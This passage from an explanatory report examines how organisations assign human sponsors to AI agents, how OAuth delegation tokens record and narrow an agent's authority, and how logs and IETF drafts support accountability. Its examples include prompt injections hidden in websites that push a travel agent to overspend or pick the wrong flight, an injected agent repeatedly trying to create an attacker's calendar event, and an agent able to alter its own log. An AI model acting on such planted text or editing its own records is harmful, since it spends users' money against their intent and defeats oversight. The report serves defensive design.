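Microsoft's documentation has been inconsistent about whether an agent must have a sponsor and whether a group can be one. In December 2025, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), its overview of agent governance described sponsors as human users whom a company could assign after creating an agent. By March 2026, Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* described a sponsor as "not optional" and allowed groups. But in May another page still listed a sponsor as something an agent "can have", and in June the overview still had its December wording.

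The 22 July 2026 version of *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* is clearer. It lists a sponsor as "Required on create" for both agent identities and blueprints, meaning each must have at least one sponsor when it is created, and it allows the sponsor to be a person or a group. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the same log's index of changes, showed no later change to this requirement as of 3 November 2026, so the rule is current. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups.

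The one exemption is the blueprint principal, which needs no sponsor at creation. Entra creates this local object when a company installs a blueprint from an outside publisher, and the object can then create agents in that company's directory. Each agent identity it creates does need a sponsor.

Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (dated 1 May 2026) also requires any new group sponsor to be either a Microsoft 365 group or a dynamic group, whose members Entra selects by a rule such as "everyone in the sales department". Existing sponsor groups of other kinds continue to work. Microsoft made the change so that the system could quickly look up who is responsible for an agent. It doesn't discuss whether groups make good decisions.

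In Microsoft Entra, an agent's sponsor depends on how the agent was created. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names nobody, Entra makes that employee the sponsor. This default doesn't apply to Agent ID administrators, because Microsoft doesn't want them to become responsible for every agent they set up. If the employee names a colleague, Entra records only the colleague. When a program creates an agent with no user present, the program has to name the sponsor. The creation rules include no step for the named person to accept the role, so an employee could become accountable for an agent because a program named them, without having agreed to it.

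Even so, Entra is stricter than some alternatives. HashiCorp, which sells the credential storage product Vault, has an *Agent registry* in which the field for the person or team responsible for an agent is optional.

### What a sponsor can approve

A sponsor mostly asks for access on the agent's behalf and explains why the agent needs it. Access usually comes as an access package, a bundle of permissions that can include group memberships, rights to call other software and administrative roles in Entra. According to Microsoft, the agent can request a package programmatically, its sponsor can request one for it, or an administrator can assign one directly. Requests go to the approvers the company has chosen for that package.

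Microsoft also describes sponsors as approving access, and a company can give them that power. A sponsor's approval provides a human check on requests the agent makes, but the company needs a second approver for requests the sponsor makes. Direct assignment has a different weakness, because an administrator can give the agent access that its sponsor never requested. The sponsor can look up the agent's access in a web portal, but has to remember to check.

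When an agent's access package is about to expire, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension or let it lapse. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. An inattentive sponsor therefore interrupts the agent's work rather than leaving it with access that nobody has reconsidered. This protection covers only access packages with an end date, and an agent may also hold permissions inherited from its blueprint.

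The sponsor's knowledge of the business is more valuable during a security incident. If the North American agent sends 2,000 emails overnight, the security team can see the emails but may not know whether the sales department had planned a campaign. The sponsor can tell them, and can disable the agent if it had not.

### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft states that if the head of North American sales resigns, sponsorship of the agent passes automatically to that person's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that unless the company has set up notifications, the new sponsor will not know they are responsible for the agent, which keeps all its permissions.

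The transfer may not happen in every case. Microsoft's instructions for administrators list "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task they can select for a workflow that runs when employees move or leave, which would be unnecessary if Entra always made the transfer automatically. The task also works only if Microsoft's directory lists a manager for the person leaving. A company that relies on the transfer would be wise to test it with a trial account before a real sponsor leaves.

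When a sponsor leaves and their manager takes over, the agents still have a named sponsor, but one chosen for their position rather than their knowledge of the agents. This also moves responsibility upwards. If six team leaders each sponsor 30 agents and all leave over a few years, their common manager could inherit 180 agents without having chosen any of them.

SailPoint, which sells a competing identity product, lets a company name up to ten additional owners in advance. One of them takes over if the primary owner's account becomes inactive. This takes more work at the start, but the company can choose people who know the agent while the primary owner is still there to explain it.

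### How sponsorship becomes a formality

An orphaned agent still has access but no longer has an active sponsor. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses "orphaned AI identity" for a different problem, an agent that stays active after its project has ended. The two problems need different remedies, because transferring sponsorship to a manager replaces a missing sponsor but doesn't help when an agent has a valid sponsor and is no longer of use to anyone.

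Microsoft is testing a policy to find unused agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, whose summaries are AI-generated, reports that the policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Administrators have to turn the policy on, and they can name fallback recipients for the notices, which is useful because an agent may not have an owner. The policy would miss an active agent that no longer serves a purpose. For example, if an agent compiles a nightly sales report for a team that no longer exists, only a person who knows what the report was for can catch the problem.

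Other policies in preview can require sponsors to reconfirm periodically that an agent is needed, and can set a minimum number of sponsors. Staff at Microsoft (2026) said in a public question session on 12 May 2026 that companies were handling such reviews manually and that more automation would follow. A reconfirmation rule ensures that somebody responds, but they may do so with a single click.

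#### Groups in which nobody decides

Group sponsorship avoids dependence on one employee. According to Microsoft, all direct members of a sponsoring group have sponsor rights over the agent. If twelve people receive a notice about the agent, any of them can act, and each can reasonably assume that another will. If nobody acts, the agent loses access when the notice concerns an expiring access package, but it keeps running when the notice concerns whether to retire it.

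A dynamic group can also leave an agent without a human sponsor. If the membership rule selects "everyone in North American sales" and the company renames that department, the rule may match nobody. A rota that puts one member on duty at a time would keep the benefits of a group and still give the security team a person to call.

#### The time available for each agent

Even a willing sponsor may have too many agents to oversee. A sponsor with N agents and H hours a month for reviews can spend an average of H/N hours a month on each agent. The following table uses two illustrative assumptions, that H is two hours and that a proper review, in which the sponsor checks the agent's purpose, access and recent activity, takes ten minutes.

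| Agents | Monthly time for each agent | Time to review all of them properly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | Less than a month |
| 50 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | About 4 months |
| 200 | 36 seconds | Nearly 17 months |
| 1,000 | About 7 seconds | Nearly 7 years |

With 200 agents, the sponsor has 36 seconds a month for each, perhaps enough to read an agent's name and description and click "renew". One incident that took an hour would cut this to 18 seconds. Reviewing all 200 properly every month would take more than 33 hours.

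A sponsor can improve on the average by reviewing features that agents share. If the 200 agents come from five blueprints, the sponsor could spend 24 minutes a month on each blueprint's permissions, though this wouldn't show whether the South American team still uses its agent. Or the sponsor could spend six minutes on each of the 20 agents that handle money or customer data. That is probably the best use of two hours, but the other 180 agents would then have a sponsor in name only. The remaining options are to give the sponsor more time, limit how many agents one person can sponsor, or run fewer agents.

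### Survey evidence on ownership

Nobody seems to have counted how many agents lack an active sponsor. The closest figures come from two online surveys of IT and security professionals, run in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association. Companies that sell identity products for AI agents funded both surveys and helped write the questions, and they had an interest in results that showed a problem.

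Aembit financed the first survey, which had 228 responses. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 9% of respondents said no team clearly owned decisions about how agents sign in and what they can access. Asked who would be responsible if an agent did something unintended, 53% named security, IT or development teams, only 18% named business or product owners, 9% said several teams would share responsibility, and 15% were unsure. Microsoft expects sponsors to come mainly from the business side, so its model would require many of these organisations to move responsibility to people who don't hold it now.

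Baron also found that only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, while 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's account. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) When an agent borrows an account, the company may have no separate record for the agent in which to name its sponsor. Some of the survey's conclusions are stronger than its data. For example, according to its summary, 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents' actions from those of humans, but this is everyone except the 32% who could do so "very clearly", and may include some who could do so fairly well.

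Token Security financed the second survey, which had 418 responses. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The unknown agents may still have had owners, since a developer can be looking after an agent that the security department doesn't know about. The lack of formal retirement processes is more worrying for sponsorship, because a sponsor who decides that an agent is no longer needed must have a way to retire it.

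Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, found a much lower figure. According to IT Brief UK, 7% of the organisations Gravitee surveyed had named a single individual accountable for the behaviour of their AI agents. They named senior executives such as the chief information officer. The 7% does not measure how many agents have sponsors, because an executive who answers for every agent in a company has a different job from a sponsor who knows one of them.

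### What the record does in law

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the strongest legal case for tying agents to humans. In its example, a user in 2030 lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's access points. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

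To decide negligence, a court asks whether a particular person took reasonable care. In this story, that could be the user, who approved the job without reading the details; a network-mapping service, which may have given false assurances; or one of the developers, who may have released a careless model. Each knew different things and could have taken different precautions. Arbel and colleagues argue that the assessment of negligence "cannot even begin" until someone identifies the agent that acted and the human who sent it. They call the link between agent and human "thin identity" and compare it with the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

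They also explain that people may not provide the link voluntarily, because anyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability for what it does and so has a reason to prefer that its actions be hard to trace. This is an argument for making identifiers compulsory, at least for agents that can do serious harm. It doesn't show that each agent needs an individual sponsor, because in many cases a victim needs only to find the organisation behind the agent.

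#### Why the organisation usually answers first

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an example. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It then argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

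The tribunal rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision has limited weight as a precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and does not bind other courts. The chatbot also only answered questions and took no actions through other systems. But the reasoning would apply easily to an AI sales agent that promised a customer a nonexistent discount.

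The chatbot that Moffatt used was on Air Canada's own site, so nobody doubted whose it was, and Moffatt did not need to find the employee responsible for it. In the home internet case, the victim has no organisation to sue until someone finds out on whose behalf the agent acted. An identifier that leads to a company would give the victim an organisation to sue, even if it did not identify the employee responsible.

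Agency law, the body of rules on acting for others, leads to a similar result. Arbel and colleagues draw on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law. Under it, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Anyone who acts through an agent also answers for conduct they authorised, and for their own negligence in selecting or supervising the agent. These rules assume the agent is a person, and the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A claimant suing the company might therefore argue that it used a dangerous tool carelessly, or ask the court to extend the rules on employees by analogy.

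#### The sponsor's own position

Under these rules, naming an employee as sponsor does not make that person the agent's employer or the party it acts for. The North American sales agent works for the company, much as a junior salesperson would, and the head of sales supervises it. But employees are still liable for their own wrongs, even those they commit at work. A sponsor who knew that the agent was deceiving customers and renewed its access anyway could be personally liable, largely because of that decision rather than the title.

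The record is more likely to matter as evidence. Suppose customers complained about false discounts in May, and the sponsor extended the agent's access to the pricing system in June. The extension would help a claimant argue that the company knew of the problem and let the agent continue. A record that the sponsor had investigated and restricted the agent would help the company. Neither inference is safe if the sponsor was one of 40 people in a group, or inherited the agent without being told.

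Finding a responsible human also has limits as a remedy. Arbel and colleagues point out that the person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even careful people, they argue, can't foresee or monitor every decision an agent makes, since constant supervision would cancel the benefit of having one. They propose an "A-corp", a legal entity that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own, and that could lose its own assets if it caused harm. This relies on AI systems responding to the threat of losing resources, which is far from established. Even without that proposal, their point about foresight raises the question of how much blame a sponsor should bear.

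### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that operator had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed a valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was in fact stuck open. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators.

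Sponsors are at high risk of the same treatment. In Entra, they can't change an agent's settings or credentials, and they may have inherited the agent without being told. But if the agent harms a customer, an investigator will find the sponsor's name first. The company could blame the sponsor and avoid asking why it had given one person two hours a month to oversee 200 agents.

Kurtz and Krawiecka include a related failure among the 37 risks in their AI-Identity Risk Taxonomy. They define "human oversight nominalism" as assigning people to oversee AI systems without equipping them to do it, which satisfies the form of a regulation but defeats its purpose. They rate its severity as high, though they acknowledge that their ratings rest on expert judgement and have not yet been tested against incident data. They still want every AI identity to have a designated human owner from creation to retirement,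 as set out in their Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a separate framework of controls. They give a higher severity rating, critical, to another of the 37 risks, that responsibility spreads across so many parties that nobody bears any.

The main reply to the crumple-zone objection is that a sponsor can be useful without being at fault. Alarm companies keep the names of keyholders for the buildings they monitor. When an alarm goes off at night, they call the keyholder, who can open the door and say whether anybody should be inside. The call doesn't imply that the keyholder did anything wrong. Similarly, if the North American sales agent starts offering 90% discounts at two in the morning, the security team needs a sponsor who can say whether the discounts are genuine and disable the agent without waiting for an administrator.

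This is a good argument for recording a contact, even if the sponsor has no technical knowledge. It doesn't fully answer Elish, because a company that keeps the record for emergencies can later use it to allocate blame. Sponsors have to be protected by what the company agrees beforehand. A sponsor can fairly answer for their own decisions, such as requesting access that the agent didn't need or ignoring a clear warning. If the blueprint's credentials are stolen, the owner or whoever else managed them should answer for it, and an administrator should answer for access they assigned directly. If the sponsor missed a warning because it was one of several hundred that week, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the workload.

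The role is therefore fair to the extent that the sponsor has the power, information and time to act. Entra provides the power to stop an agent and some of the information, but only the employer can provide the time. To judge whether the discounts at two in the morning were legitimate, the head of sales would also need to know who asked the agent for them, but the sponsorship record contains the same name whoever asked.

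## How does a record show on whose authority an agent acted?

An agent can keep the same sponsor for years while its principal changes with every request, so both must be traceable from its log. If the travel-booking agent's log named only its sponsor, the IT manager, complaints about trips would go to someone who had seen none of the requests. If the log named only the accountant who requested the flight, the company would know whom to ask about the trip but not who could stop the agent.

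The company can look up an agent's sponsor later, as long as the log holds the agent's identifier and the sponsorship register keeps dates. Without dates, someone investigating a March booking in November might question a manager who inherited the agent in June. The company can't look up the principal in a register, so the system has to record the principal's name when the request arrives. Some actions have no principal. For example, an agent that checks fares every night on a schedule acts on its own authority, so the sponsor is the only person to ask about it.

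Ramil and colleagues make a similar distinction in their ABCD framework. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, and delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In their design, however, the owner also issues the delegation credential. That suits someone who runs a personal assistant, but at the travel company the accountant needs to give authority to an agent that someone else is responsible for.

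### What each arrangement leaves in the log

Suppose the agent buys a $420 ticket at 10:07. What the ticket seller's log contains depends on how the agent got access.

| Arrangement | Log entry | Which agent acted? | Who asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | `10:07 travel-service paid $420` | Unclear if several programs use the account | Not recorded |
| Impersonation | `10:07 accountant paid $420` | Not recorded; the entry looks like a human purchase | Apparently the accountant |
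| Delegation | `10:07 travel-agent, for accountant, paid $420` | The travel agent | The accountant |

NIST staff warn that sharing credentials, whether between humans or agents, creates gaps in accountability. If five agents share an account and one buys a ticket, each agent's developer can plausibly say that another agent bought it. NIST staff consider these gaps most serious in fields such as finance and health, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction later.

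The standard definitions of impersonation and delegation come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. Under impersonation, the relying service cannot tell the agent from the person, while under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the service can see that it represents someone else. Impersonation need not give the agent broad access, because the issuing system can limit the credential to certain actions, a short period or a single use. Its main fault is that the record doesn't show whether the person or the agent acted. The accountant could take the blame for the agent's purchase, or could buy a ticket personally and blame the agent.

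A delegation entry is better evidence, but it shows only that the agent held the accountant's authority when it paid, not that the accountant wanted this ticket.

### What a token contains

OAuth 2.0 is a common way for one online service to get limited access to another without the user's password, for example when a calendar application reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The user signs in to an authorisation server and approves the access. The server then issues the application a token to present with each request. Many tokens are short lists of statements, called claims, with the server's digital signature. The service that receives the token can read the claims and check the signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters a claim.

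A delegation token has four main claims. The subject identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor identifies the agent now using it. The scope lists what the token allows, and the expiry gives the time after which services should refuse it.

In a token exchange, a program trades a token it holds for a new one that a server issues for the next step. The program sends the server a subject token, which identifies the person, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. If it sends no actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. The person's token can also contain a claim that names who may act for them, which the server can check before the exchange. Jones and colleagues advise care about who may request an exchange, because if the server doesn't authenticate the requester, a thief can trade one stolen token for others.

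### A $600 grant in two hops

At 10:00, the accountant authorises the travel agent for 15 minutes to find and book a flight costing up to $600. The agent presents the accountant's token and its own to the authorisation server, which issues a token naming both of them. By 10:06, the agent has chosen a $420 flight. To have a payment sub-agent buy it, the agent requests a narrower token from the server, this time presenting the sub-agent's identity token as the actor token.

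| Field | Travel agent's token | Payment sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accountant | Accountant |
| Current actor | Travel agent | Payment sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Travel agent |
| Scope | Search flights, book flights, pay up to $600 | Pay up to $450 |
| Intended service | Booking and payment services | Payment service |
| Expiry | 10:15 | 10:11 |

The subject stays the same at both hops, so the payment service can record that the purchase was made on the accountant's authority, even though it deals with a sub-agent the accountant has never heard of. The sub-agent can't search for flights or pay more than $450.

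The rule that keeps the grant from growing is attenuation: the child's scope is a subset of the parent's. If a scope is the set of all requests that a token allows, then

S(child) ⊆ S(parent).

The sub-agent's token satisfies the rule because any payment within a $450 limit is also within a $600 limit. The token must also expire no later than the travel agent's, and 10:11 is earlier than 10:15.

Suppose that hidden text on a hotel website leads the travel agent to try to spend $900. If the agent requests a $900 token for a sub-agent, the server refuses because the agent's own token is limited to $600. If the sub-agent instead tries to pay $900 with the token it already has, the payment service refuses because that token's limit is $450. Neither check requires detecting that the agent was deceived.

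The company has to build the server's part of this check itself. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might have a narrower scope, but they don't require it. In their sample delegation, the new token has the same scope as the token the client traded in and expires about 59 minutes after it. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation among AI agents, distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from attenuating it. A server could issue the sub-agent a $600 token, or even a $900 one, and still list every actor correctly.

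Comparing scopes is also harder than the dollar example suggests. The standard treats a scope as a list of text strings whose meaning each service decides, so a server has no built-in way to determine that "pay up to $450" is narrower than "pay up to $600". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that attenuation requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the field. Amounts of money have an obvious order, but it is less clear whether permission to change any booking made this week is narrower than permission to cancel one booking made last year, since neither contains the other.

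#### Limits that several agents share

A set of valid child tokens can still exceed the parent's limit. If the travel agent starts two payment sub-agents and gives each a $450 token, both tokens satisfy the subset rule, but together the sub-agents can spend $900. One sub-agent could do the same by making two $450 payments, if the service checks each payment separately. The company probably meant a total limit, which for payments x₁ to xₙ is

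x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 600.

A fixed token can't enforce a limit on total spending, because the amount left depends on what the agents have already spent. According to *Bounded Agents*, token exchange doesn't account for such earlier actions. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes keeping a running account outside the agents. Before each payment, a system checks the per-transaction and total limits, reserves the money in one indivisible step, and only then issues a single-use credential. The reservation stops two simultaneous requests from claiming the same remaining $150.

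Some payment systems tie approval even more closely to the purchase. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which binds the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction and returns a receipt. Approval for the $420 flight then can't be used to buy a different item at the same price. Single-use credentials and a running total need a service that every payment passes through, which is easier to arrange for one company's card than for an agent that buys from many sellers.

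### What earlier actors in the chain are for

The sub-agent's token names the travel agent, but Jones and colleagues require the payment service to consider only the token's main claims and the current actor when deciding whether to pay. Earlier actors are "informational only". This rule prevents a service from accepting a doubtful request because a trusted agent appears in the request's history. It also means that if the company discovers at 10:08 that an intruder controls the travel agent, the payment service should not, under the standard, refuse the payment on the grounds that the token names that agent. The company has to revoke the sub-agent's token or block the sub-agent itself.

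The list of earlier actors is still useful to an investigator if it is complete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain between exchanges. One authorisation server might copy the travel agent's name into the new token while another drops it, and both tokens would be valid.

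The draft defines six profiles for handling the chain. They differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees, from all of it to the current actor alone, and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Partial disclosure is useful because the airline that sells the ticket has little reason to know which agents the accountant's employer runs. But it also means the airline can't reconstruct the chain from its own record without the employer's help.

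Another proposal relies on the recipient checking every link in the delegation chain. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, warns that a verifier that checks only the final link "defeats the entire mechanism". A payment service that strictly follows RFC 8693 bases its decision on the final actor, so a company adopting the draft would have to change both its tokens and how its services check them.

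### When the grant ends too late or too early

Suppose the accountant cancels the trip at 10:08 and the authorisation server revokes the travel agent's token. The sub-agent's token may keep working until 10:11, and three minutes is long enough to buy a non-refundable ticket. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't closely link the old token to the new one, and that whether a revocation is passed on depends on the implementation.

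Beyer (2026), in *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, proposes that revocation at any step should invalidate every later step. This is the right rule for the accountant, who should be able to stop a sub-agent without knowing it exists. But Beyer defines no protocol for telling services about the revocation, and that is the step that causes the delay. *AIP* (2026), another IETF draft, uses short-lived tokens to limit the damage in ordinary cases and has services check for revocation in real time before sensitive operations. A payment would presumably count as sensitive, while a fare search might not. The check only works if the registry is reachable, so a company also has to decide whether agents may pay when the registry is down.

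Other tasks take longer than 15 minutes. The accountant might ask the agent to watch a fare until Friday and buy the ticket if the price falls below $400. By then the accountant has logged off and the original token has expired. OAuth handles this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can use to get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues say that servers typically won't issue a refresh token in a token exchange, but can do so when a program needs access after the original credential has expired and the user is gone.

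A refresh token that lasts until Friday gives a thief, or a deceived agent, several days to misuse it instead of 15 minutes. The company can compensate by limiting the token to one route, one passenger and one purchase below $400. It could also have the agent ask the accountant again when the price falls, though the fare may rise before the accountant answers. Either way, the log should record when the accountant made the request, because an entry from Friday that only names the accountant suggests that they were involved that day.

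### When the chain leaves the company

The airline must be able to verify a token signed by the accountant's employer and also interpret its claims as the employer does. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify types of actor. The airline might therefore confirm that "payment-agent-7" acted for the accountant without being able to tell whether that name refers to an AI agent, an ordinary program or an employee.

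The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, treats this as a problem of trust more than of technology. In its submission to NIST, summarised in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, it argues that most deployments rely on manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials, and that no clear chain shows who authorised the agent or on whose behalf. These workarounds break down as the number of agents grows. NIST has not settled how to handle delegation in "on behalf of" scenarios, which Booth and colleagues pose as an open question.

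#### A delegation the user signs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South, Marro and colleagues, proposes three tokens. The first identifies the user and is the same as the token in an ordinary OpenID login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

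That signature is the main addition to RFC 8693. In a standard exchange, the authorisation server attests that the accountant delegated something to the travel agent. Under the proposal, the airline could also check the accountant's signature, which would make it harder for a dishonest or compromised server to invent a delegation. The benefit depends on the accountant controlling the signing key. If software on the accountant's laptop signs whatever the agent submits, the signature is weak evidence of what the accountant knew.

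Under the proposal, the relying service also receives information about the agent's limits. In one example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the patient's record includes a video assessment, so the agent makes a recommendation without the video. It adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the token had indicated that the agent could not process video, the portal could have requested human review of the recording.

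South and colleagues recommend building the scope mainly from named resources, such as particular folders, databases or websites, because conventional software can enforce such a list exactly. They consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only limit. A language model could draft the list from the user's instructions, and the user would then review it. In their example, a user allows access to folders about one project but not to financial folders, and the model turns this into specific rules. They leave testing such translations to future work. Users who need a model to write access rules may also have trouble spotting its mistakes.

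#### Signed records for every hop

*HDP* (2026) describes a protocol called Human Delegation Provenance, in which the record starts with the human principal, the scope that person declared and the session in which they declared it. Each agent in the chain adds a signed entry. A recipient can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key and the current session identifier. For the accountant's trip, the airline could confirm, without contacting the employer, that a human had authorised the booking.

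If the accountant cancels at 10:08, an airline that checks the chain offline won't learn of it unless it is notified some other way. The link to a session is also awkward for the fare watch, which runs until Friday and may outlast the session. A valid chain shows which agents passed the instruction along, but not whether one of them had been deceived before signing.

#### Where the IETF drafts stand

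RFC 8693 is a proposed standard. The newer documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire within six months unless renewed. The table shows the status of these versions in mid-November 2026.

| Draft | What it would add | Date of version | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Rules for preserving and verifying the chain of actors | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
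| McGuinness | A common way to represent actors across token types | April 2026 | 1 November 2026 (passed) |
| Beyer | A general model that starts every chain with a human | April 2026 | 3 October 2026 (passed) |
| *Agent Delegation Profile* | Checks on every link, with personal data reduced to yes-or-no answers | September 2026 | March 2027 at the latest |
| *AIP* | Agent registry and real-time revocation checks | April 2026 | October 2026 at the latest (passed) |

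An expired draft may have a successor under a new name or number. Prasad and colleagues addressed their April version to one IETF working group and their June version to another. The file names of the drafts by Prasad, McGuinness and Beyer mark those versions as individual submissions, since drafts adopted by a working group normally have "ietf" in their names. A company that builds on any of these drafts should expect the details to change, but it can already use the subject, actor and scope claims of RFC 8693.

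### Whether anyone can trust the log

A record can't reliably show on whose authority an agent acted if the agent can rewrite it. Bengio and colleagues rightly list auditability as a separate principle from traceable identity, since an agent can have a perfect identifier and still have permission to edit the file that records its actions.

The simplest protection is to keep records outside the agent's control. In the travel example, the authorisation server can log each token it issues, the payment service can log each payment, and the travel agent can keep its own account of what it read and decided. The agent controls only its own account. If that account shows a payment of $420 and the payment service's log shows $590, an investigator should start with the payment service. South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could include the address of a log, so that outside services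 can report how the agent used them.

Companies can also make alterations visible by linking log entries. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If somebody changes the 10:07 entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, so the company needs to send the latest hash regularly to a system the intruder can't reach. The hashes can't reveal a payment that nobody logged, but comparing the log with the airline's records might.

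Logs should also include refusals. The rejected attempt to spend $900 is an early sign that something has misled the travel agent, and a log of only completed payments would omit it. But a fuller log reveals more about the accountant's movements. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the minimum necessary information in a token, in some cases only a pseudonym for the user. The company can do this and still trace the request if it keeps the link between the pseudonym and the accountant in a separate, restricted record.

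### A valid grant for a purpose nobody meant

Suppose the accountant's agent reads a travel website where hidden text falsely lists every flight but one as sold out. The agent buys the remaining flight for $590. The accountant authorised a flight for up to $600, the token is valid and the log is accurate, but the accountant would have chosen a $420 flight that was listed as sold out.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates the question of whether the policy expresses what the user intended to delegate from the question of whether the agent's actions stay within that policy. Tokens and attenuation deal with the second question. Another IETF draft, *Intent Provenance Protocol* (2026), illustrates the gap with a finance chief whose instruction passes through several agents and ends in eleven wire transfers worth $340 million. The draft claims that its protocol can determine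 with cryptographic precision whether the last transfer matches what the finance chief meant or only what they said. Cryptography can prove which words the finance chief approved and which transfers followed, but the finance chief, and possibly a court, would still have to settle what an ambiguous instruction meant.

A more modest approach derives narrower permissions from each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a layer that turns the user's request into a certificate of intent, hides the tools the task doesn't need, and checks each action against the certificate. The certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, so if the system misreads the request, it may block useful work or leave too much access in place, but it can't grant new permissions.

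#### The HAID proposal

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, submitted *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (HAID) to NIST in April 2026. The proposal combines several of these ideas. Under HAID, every agent traces back to a real and unique human, whom services know only by a pseudonym. The agent may keep its identity across tasks, but its authority lasts for one task and covers only what the person declared they wanted. Each further delegation must be signed and narrower than the one before.

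The filing describes its contribution as a blueprint rather than new methods. It cites *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation's 2025 survey of the authorisation problems that agents raise, on the need to narrow scope along a chain. HAID adds a particular way of connecting that narrowing to a person's stated intent.

The filing's boldest claim is that binding authority to intent has shown "near-perfect injection resistance on standardized benchmarks". Its introduction gives no figures. The claim probably rests on tests of intent-based access control, which is one of HAID's building blocks. A developer's post, *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*, reports such a test. In the system tested, a language model reads the user's request and address book before the agent sees any outside material, and writes a list of permitted actions. If the user asks the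 agent to email Bob a summary, the list contains only Bob's address. Conventional software then checks every action against the list.

The developers used AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents complete tasks and how often prompt injections succeed. They ran 40 tasks with six types of injection, for 240 runs in each of two modes.

| Mode | What the list allows | Injections blocked | Tasks completed without human help |
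|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only what the user explicitly asked for | 240 of 240 | 33.3% |
| Permissive | The request and reasonable steps towards it | 237 of 240 (98.8%) | 65.8% |

The blocking figures support "near-perfect", at least on this benchmark. In one run the agent fell for an injection and tried ten times to create a calendar event for the attacker. The software refused each time, and the agent then answered the user's original question. But the strict mode that achieved these figures completed only a third of tasks. The developers estimate that it would complete about 80% if users approved the missing permissions, which they expect users to do "without hesitation". NIST staff warn that this kind of habitual approval is a weakness. The post also reports 16 failures in strict mode, which is hard to reconcile with a 33.3% completion rate on either 40 tasks or 240 runs.

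If the 240 runs were independent, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. The runs were not fully independent, because the same tasks and injections recurred.

AgentDojo may also have become too easy to show much about a defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on the benchmark's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of tasks and injections in each condition. None of the attacks succeeded, even with no defence. The sample is small enough that a true success rate of up to about 14% would fit that result. Still, it shows that the model alone can produce a score of zero, so a claim like HAID's needs a comparison with the same model unprotected.

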